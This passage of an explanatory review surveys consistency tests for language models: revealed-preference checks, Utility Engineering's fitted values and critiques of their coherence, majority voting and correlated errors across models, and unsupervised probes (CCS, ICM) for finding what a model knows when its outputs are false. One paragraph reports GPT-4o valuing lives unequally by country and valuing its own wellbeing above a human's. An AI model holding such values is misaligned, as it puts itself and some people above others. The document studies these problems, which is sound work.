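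Chen and colleagues recognized that a model could get a high index by clustering its choices in one corner, as the sugar assistant does, so they checked whether GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. The rank correlation between relative quantities and relative prices was −0.95 or stronger in all four versions, close to the ideal of −1. This shows that GPT-3.5 responded to prices, but it doesn't rule out a bad goal. An assistant that always spends 99% of the budget on sugar and 1% on vegetables buys 99 × (vegetable price / sugar price) kilograms of sugar for each kilogram of vegetables. Its correlation is exactly −1, better than GPT-3.5's, and its choices also satisfy GARP.

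GPT-3.5's own choices show a milder version of the problem. Chen and colleagues estimated that the model gave meat a weight of 0.501 and tomatoes 0.499. Those purchases would be wrong for a vegetarian client, but their average index would still be 0.999.

### Values in larger models

Language models now make decisions that don't come with prices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have consistent preferences over 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, in both orders, and recorded how often each outcome won. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

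P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal means each win half the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. For any three outcomes there are eight possible patterns of pairwise choices, two of which are loops, so a model choosing at random would produce a loop 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted the largest models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

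Some of GPT-4o's values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how the model's utility grows with the number of lives saved in different countries, then calculated how many lives in one country it treats as equal to one in another. It traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A model that valued all lives equally could have passed the same consistency tests. Consistency does help an evaluator work out a model's goal, because a model whose choices contained many loops would have no stable exchange rate to estimate. The evaluator still has to judge whether that goal is acceptable.

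Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute that the preferences are so consistent. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy, and that a model with real values should also respond sensibly when an outcome gets better or worse. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each to make a seven-step ladder. After checks by people and GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained. Each model then compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed in half the trials. A model that prefers an outcome to a statement should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same statement, so a comparison passes if the outcome's win rate never falls from one step to the next.

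The table shows some of the 16 configurations tested. The second column gives the share of correct answers when the models compared steps of the same ladder directly. The last column gives the share of comparisons with a statistically significant trend across the steps.

| Model | Steps ranked correctly | Win rate never falls | Significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
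| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Average of all configurations | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

The models nearly always identified the better step, but their choices between these steps and other statements often contradicted that ranking. Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and with reasoning on it scored about the same as Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points across the three GPT-5.4 sizes but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

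This test can fail a model for a small deviation, but it passes any flat curve. A single reversed answer out of 20 can turn a rising curve into a failure, and many of the failures were probably small, since the closest ordered curve fitted the win rates well on average (R² = 0.93). A model that always answered "A" would pass every comparison, because the order is reversed in half the trials and the win rate would be exactly half at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but also the fewest significant trends, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its curves as notably flat. Flat curves aren't necessarily a fault, since a model that puts saving lives above some minor benefit should choose to save lives at every step. But the pass rate alone doesn't distinguish firm values from indifference to the details.

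The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are often far apart in value, so small inconsistencies rarely produce a loop, whereas neighboring steps on a ladder can be close enough for small inconsistencies to reverse them. Other experiments also give mixed results. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on six trade-offs of varying intensity, and the intensity significantly affected the choice in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models were coherent about the economic content of their choices but also responded to irrelevant features of the question, much as GPT-3.5 did with the reworded prices.

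Ajayi and colleagues set two separate requirements for trusting an agent, that its values be reasonable and that they be coherent. If they are right, many current models fail the second. A model with no reversals on any ladder could still trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, because each ladder tests only whether the model responds consistently to improvements in one outcome, not how much weight it gives that outcome against others.

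### Nothing left for rationality to test

Andrews rules out catching the sugar assistant with another test of rational choice, for the same reason as with Dutch books. Afriat's theorem is also an equivalence, so any test that rejected the assistant's purchases would reject choices that maximize a utility function. The equivalence is useful to an evaluator who wants to know whether choices are consistent with *some* goal, because one check covers loops of every length and the evaluator doesn't have to guess which inconsistencies to look for.

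Andrews's warning about coherent beliefs also applies to goals. Both "could be arbitrary" even in a model that satisfies all the axioms for decisions under uncertainty. Choices that maximize any well-behaved utility function will pass the test, and the client's diabetes appears in neither the prices nor the purchases, so the tester needs a separate fact about the client to find the error.

New data can still reveal inconsistencies, and a tester can also apply a stricter test than GARP. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes extensions of Afriat's theorem that check whether choices fit narrower classes of utility function. For example, some check whether choices fit expected utility theory, under which people weigh each possible result by its probability. These tests exclude more choosers, but an assistant that maximizes the expected kilograms of sugar follows expected utility theory exactly.

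A test can also check beliefs and goals together. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition, similar to GARP, for choices about how to divide money between assets that pay out in different circumstances, such as rain or sun. The choices satisfy it if and only if one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money explain them all. The test catches a system whose stated probabilities and preferences are each consistent but which fails to combine them when it acts, if that failure shows up in its investments. Andrews found no study applying the test to a language model.

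A model could pass the test and still have the wrong probabilities, the wrong utility function, or both. An investor who wrongly thinks rain is 95% likely can pass if their purchases are consistent with that belief. If the test also allows money to matter more in some circumstances than in others, we can't separate beliefs from goals by looking at the choices. Someone who buys a lot of fire insurance may overestimate the risk of a fire, or may need the money more after one.

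## Repeated answers and agreement between models

The simplest consistency test asks a model the same question more than once. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can differ. In 2023 Wang and colleagues published a method called *self-consistency*, which samples several lines of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the right answer, so developers also use it to filter data, to decide which outputs to trust, and as a reward in training.

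The method assumes that several lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer, while mistakes should lead to different wrong ones. Suppose a model attempts a problem nine times and gets the right answer, 42, on four of them. If the other five answers are 36, 40, 44, 48 and 54, then 42 wins with four votes, and each wrong answer gets one. If all five are 36, then 36 wins by five votes to four. The model was right equally often in both cases, but someone who saw only the votes would be slightly more confident in 36 in the second case than in 42 in the first, because it won with five votes instead of four.

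Taking more samples doesn't help if the wrong attempts give the same answer, because the vote then picks the answer the model gives most often. The table shows how often the vote is right when each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and ties are broken at random.

| Samples | Wrong answers all differ | Wrong answers all the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 35% |
| 9 | 94% | 27% |
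| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

### Most errors pass the filter

How well agreement indicates a correct answer therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are consistent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova measured this on 800 financial questions, 200 from each of four sets. Three sets were multiple-choice questions from professional exams. The fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables and has no answer options. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each original question and up to ten kinds of variant, with three variants of each kind. Some variants paraphrased or translated the question, shuffled or relabelled the options, reworded the wrong options, or added true or irrelevant text. Others swapped symmetric conditions, asked for different reasoning, or negated the question, which changes the right answer.

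For multiple-choice questions, the consistency score is 1 − H/log n, where n is the number of answers and H is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. The score is 1 if all the answers match and 0 if they all differ. Zhang describes 0.8 as the standard threshold for filters of this kind. The table divides the 23,170 observations, each pairing one question with one kind of variant, by whether the score reached 0.8 and whether the model's answer was right.

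| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 (passes) | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 (fails) | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Consistency was evidence of correctness here. Answers that failed the filter were wrong about a third of the time, and discarding them cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But 60.2% of wrong answers passed, compared with 92.5% of right ones, so in the Bayesian calculation for passed tests, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.925/0.602, or about 1.5. Anyone who treated the passed answers as verified would still accept 1,213 wrong ones.

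Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 only lowers the share of observations that are consistent errors from 5.24% to 5.05%. On multiple-choice questions it can't remove any, because every threshold between 0.6 and 1 requires all four answers (the original and three variants) to agree. If one differs from the rest, the score falls to 0.59.

Zhang also reports that in 942 of the consistent errors (77.7%), the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The remaining 271 equal the number of consistent errors on FinQA, so the multiple-choice errors were probably all identical, as the scoring rule requires. The 77.7% may therefore reflect the mix of datasets more than how persistent the errors were. The share of errors that passed the consistency test is more informative, ranging from 48% on the easier analyst exam to 83% on FinQA. These figures are less precise than 23,170 observations would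 suggest, because they come from only 800 questions and one misconception can be counted many times.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be weak evidence that the majority answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from three OpenAI models, 50 at a time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement multiplied the odds of being right by only about 1.2. The multiplier was about 1.6 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was slightly more accurate on the same questions.

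The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, so Ding reran 48 of the questions with a fixed prompt and known versions. Both models got 48% right, but GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent, with an average agreement of 89% compared with 82% for the other model. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. A model that favors the second option can repeat its answer regardless of the question's content. Shuffling the options would reveal this.

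### Errors without variety

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that repeated sampling misses. They called an error self-consistent if the model's default answer was wrong and 15 random samples all meant the same thing as that answer. They tested several error detectors, scoring each by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5.

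One detector measures how much the meaning of an answer varies across samples. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on errors that varied but 0.46 on consistent ones. The second score is near chance almost by definition, since consistent errors have no variety to detect. More surprisingly, detectors that don't compare samples also did worse on consistent errors. One based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and one that asks the model whether its answer is true fell from 0.76 to 0.63.

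Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on these questions, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors as the models improved. If an evaluator uses an older model to estimate what share of wrong answers pass a consistency test, the estimate will probably be too low for a newer model.

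### What reasoning does to errors

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in training as well as size, so comparing them can't show what makes errors consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, using the same weights (learned parameters) in both modes.

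Althoubi measured how alike the wrong answers are with a *collision index*. If n of the samples for a problem are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

This index is the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random without replacement, give the same answer. In the earlier example, the index for the five wrong answers is 0 if they all differ and 1 if they are all 36. If three are 36 and two are 48, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.4.

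Two sizes of Qwen3 answered each problem eight times in each mode. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are mathematics benchmarks with open-ended answers, and the other two are multiple choice. The table shows the average index and then the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right.

| Benchmark | Model size | Index, reasoning off | Index, reasoning on | Under half right, off | Under half right, on |
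|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
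| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of the index rising in all ten would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they involve only two sets of weights.

Harder problems might also produce more similar mistakes. Reasoning eliminates many errors on easier problems, so the two modes make their errors on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, but the index still rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124. Most of those nine increases have wide margins of error, and only four clearly exclude zero on their own, so the evidence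 comes mainly from the index rising in all nine.

On MATH-500, a vote of eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors made with one sample, both for reasoning models and for models without reasoning. More similar errors should make voting less useful, and the vote did add less accuracy for reasoning models (1.1 percentage points, against 3.5 for the others), but they also had fewer errors to fix. These figures include four models from other families.

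The net harm was small because reasoning had two opposing effects. Voting almost never overturned the right answer when most samples were right, so similar errors matter mainly on problems where fewer than half are. Reasoning reduced the average share of these problems from 36.9% to 13.6%. Among those with at least one right sample, voting picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. We'd expect a lower rate for reasoning models if similar errors hurt voting, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

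Weighting the votes by signs of the model's confidence didn't help either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests.

### Models that approve their own work

Some researchers use "self-consistency" for a different test, in which a model judges its own output. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked models to produce something with a stated property and then asked the same models whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve the new question. Scores run from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

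One study compared ten models' scores on consistency tests with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam. In the fitted statistical model, a 0.1 increase in self-consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

This is weaker evidence than the experiments with reasoning turned on and off. The data are observational and include only ten models. The link also disappeared within individual models, which were no more likely to repeat mistakes about the medical concepts on which they were most self-consistent. The link weakened considerably when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed one of the twelve tests, in which the model assesses a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could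 score higher on some of these tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept. Still, their results don't support choosing the more self-consistent model for medical work.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

If a model repeats its own mistakes, an evaluator can compare its answers with a different model's. Software engineers applied the same idea decades ago in *N-version programming*, where separate teams write programs from one specification and the system uses the majority's output. Some engineers also proposed comparing two versions during testing and treating any output they agreed on as correct, to avoid working out the right outputs by hand. Both uses depend on the programs failing independently.

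Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

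The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed. Programs that fail on the same test can give different outputs, which a comparison would catch, so agreement between wrong programs could have misled an evaluator on at most 1,255 tests.

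The shared mistakes were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one program checked only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not to the specification. About half the faults they found involved two or more programs.

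Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. A later experiment with AI programmers reproduced the main result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents built on models from several companies. They obtained 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the 200-test screen. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

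Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131, and 68% of the 17,296 possible trios had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once in a million tests. The usual reliability calculation, which assumes independence, would therefore have underestimated the failures by a factor of more than a hundred.

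### Different models, same wrong answers

Language models also get the same items wrong. In Zhang's experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 4,264 items in common. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 45 of these items. Both were wrong on 282, and on 159 of those both were consistently wrong. The shared consistent errors alone are 3.5 times the total number of shared errors expected under independence.

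Hard questions could produce much of this overlap without any shared misconception, because both models are more likely to miss them. A useful further measure is therefore how often two models that are both wrong choose the *same* wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

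One tempting wrong option may be enough to explain why models agree. An evaluator who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether the answer they agree on is correct. Kim and colleagues showed that a model marking other models' answers gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It also marked down more accurate models when they were right and it was wrong.

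Adding more models to the vote doesn't necessarily correct errors, because models can make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, in a test of 15 models, those that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

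A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

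All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those (90.9%), whereas a unanimous verdict from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. However, the panel was also worth only two to two and a half independent votes on a different kind of reasoning task, where the correct answers are less disputed.

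Average correlations don't determine how much to trust a unanimous vote. Suppose there are two panels, each made up of three models, A, B and C. Each panel answers four questions, and models that get the same question wrong give the same wrong answer.

| Question | Wrong in panel 1 | Wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

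In both panels, every model is wrong on half the questions, and every pair of models is wrong together on a quarter of the questions, as independence predicts, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But panel 1 is unanimous only on question 4, where it is right, and panel 2 is unanimous only on question 1, where it is wrong. An evaluator who knew every model's accuracy and every pairwise correlation therefore still couldn't tell whether to believe a unanimous answer.

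Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together. A method that picks one of the models' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong, so this rate limits how accurate any such method can be. Among 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

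### When a second model helps

Some evidence on shared errors is more encouraging. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. A second model would have disagreed, or at least answered inconsistently, on most of the rest. Tan and colleagues' questions had no answer options, so there were many more ways to be wrong than on Kim and colleagues' four-option ones. The second model was also much larger, and could probably answer some questions that the first one couldn't. The 9.6% could still be higher than expected if the models' errors were independent, because the expected rate depends on how often the larger model makes consistent errors overall.

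Choosing a more accurate second model can matter more than choosing a different one. Suppose two models judge false claims, wrongly accepting them at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate at which both accept the same false claim into two parts:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

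If each model accepts 10% of false claims and ρ is 0.3, both accept the same false claim in 1% + 0.3 × 9% = 3.7% of cases. Reducing ρ to 0.2 lowers this rate to 2.8%. Halving both models' error rates while keeping ρ at 0.3 lowers it to about 1.7%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using classifiers trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the rate of shared false acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

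They also combined agreement between models with a negation test, this time including the models' ordinary yes/no answers. They gave two models pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false claim, and an evaluator can count such cases without knowing which claim is false.

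That count is a minimum for the number of shared errors. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, these contradictions accounted for between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. When both models do this, they make the same yes/no swap that lets a completely wrong answer sheet pass the negation rule. They agree and neither contradicts itself, so their answers look just like those of two correct models.

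## Using consistency to find what a model knows

A language model can give a false answer even when it has the information to give a true one. Models trained to imitate human writing repeat common misconceptions, and models trained to please human raters can make errors the raters don't notice. But a model's internal computations may also be evidence of what it knows. As the model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which might encode whether a statement is true even if the model then outputs the opposite.

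When researchers know the right answers, they can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict them from the model's activations. For questions that nobody can answer, they have no answers to train it on. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed using consistency instead. They assumed that truth obeys rules, such as the negation rule, that few other features of a text obey. If so, searching the activations for something that obeys those rules should find truth.

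### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), pairs each question with both possible answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and exactly one of these statements is true. The researcher runs the model on each version, x⁺ and x⁻, and records its activations at the end of the text, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

The most obvious difference between the versions is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" versions. The probe converts the normalised activations φ̃ into a probability that the statement is true:

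p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the weights θ and the constant b, and leaves the language model as it is. It minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is the squared violation of the negation rule. A probe can trivially minimize this loss alone by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The confidence loss rules out that solution, because it is 0.25 for that probe and reaches zero only if one statement in the pair gets a probability of zero. A probe that gives 0 to everything would have a confidence loss of zero but a consistency loss of 1. The lowest total loss for a constant probe is 0.2, which it reaches by always giving 0.4. A probe that gives 1 to one statement in each pair and 0 to the other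 has a total loss of zero.

To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The losses don't determine whether "above 0.5" means yes or no, because a probe with zero loss still has zero loss if we swap all its answers. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the right answers and kept the better one, so their evaluation used a little information from labels. They suggest that statements containing "and" could show which reading is right without labels. A probe with its answers swapped would count "A and B" as true whenever it counted at least one of them as true.

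CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on the right answers. In another test, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the CCS probe on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. So activations can be more reliable than outputs. However, the false answers may not have caused the drop in UnifiedQA's accuracy, because a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

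The results are weaker evidence that consistency finds the truth. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that does not use the negation rule. It takes the difference between the activations of each question's two versions and finds the direction in which these differences vary most, their first principal component. It scored 70.1%, so the negation rule added only about one percentage point.

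### Probes that found something else

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the losses can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be such a feature, equal to 1 or 0 for each question, and consider the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

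The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. Squares can't be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h, so the probe outputs the feature's value whether or not the feature is related to truth.

The table shows a probe that detects whether a question begins with "Is".

| Question | Right answer | Begins with "Is" | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss |
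|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Do spiders have six legs? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe has a loss of zero but gets two of the four questions wrong. A probe that gave every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.1 would get all four right, but its loss would be 0.01. There are 16 ways to answer four yes/no questions, and for each there is a probe with zero loss.

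A second theorem covers probes that aren't fully confident. It uses a corrected confidence loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. For any chosen questions, replacing each of the two probabilities p with 1 − p then leaves the loss unchanged. So for every probe and every possible set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that this proves only that such probes exist. Training may not find them, and a probe that only takes a weighted sum of activations may not be able to express them. Normalisation rules out at least the features that are the same for every question. The normalised activations average to zero in both groups, so the inputs to σ average b for both the "Yes" and "No" versions. The probe therefore can't give probabilities near 1 to all of one group and near 0 to all of the other. Most other features remain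 possible, especially if the activations contain more numbers than there are statements to fit. Which one the probe detects depends on what stands out in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, then trained 50 CCS probes, each from a different random start, on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy, and the principal-component method also found the word. Probes trained on the right answers still worked well, so the activations did contain the information about the reviews.

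Real datasets don't have the word "banana" added at random, so the next experiment added an opinion instead, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", also chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, not the sentiment of the review. The effect was weaker in a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, where Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat the opinion several times. They acknowledge that the probes may have tracked only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than a belief.

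In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, and included examples of her doing so. It did not give her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while performing well on other topics. Someone who checked such a probe only on the other topics would have had good reason to trust it.

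### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by adding a second requirement to consistency. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), searches for a complete set of true/false labels for a dataset. It prefers labels that are *mutually predictable*, meaning that the model can infer each one after seeing all the others. The score of a labelled dataset D is

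U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the model's probability for it, I(D) counts logical contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
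4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Logic requires opposite labels within each pair, so it allows both "false, true, false, true" and "false, true, true, false", though the second would mean approving of both honesty and cheating on tests. Mutual predictability distinguishes the two sets. Suppose the model gives each label in the first set a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, and each label in the second set a probability of 0.4. The logarithms of these probabilities sum to −0.42 for the first set and −3.67 for the second, so the first scores higher. The reverse of the first set, "true, false, true, false", is just as orderly, but it scores lower because the model has learned what "harmless" means, whereas CCS had no such way to tell a set of labels from its reverse.

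Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one gradually. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, which helps it escape poor early choices. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

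The table compares fine-tuning a Llama 3.1 model on ICM's labels, fine-tuning on labels from outside the model, and using a CCS probe. The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two readings.

| Task | ICM | CCS | External labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
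| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | not tested | 80.5% (correct labels) |

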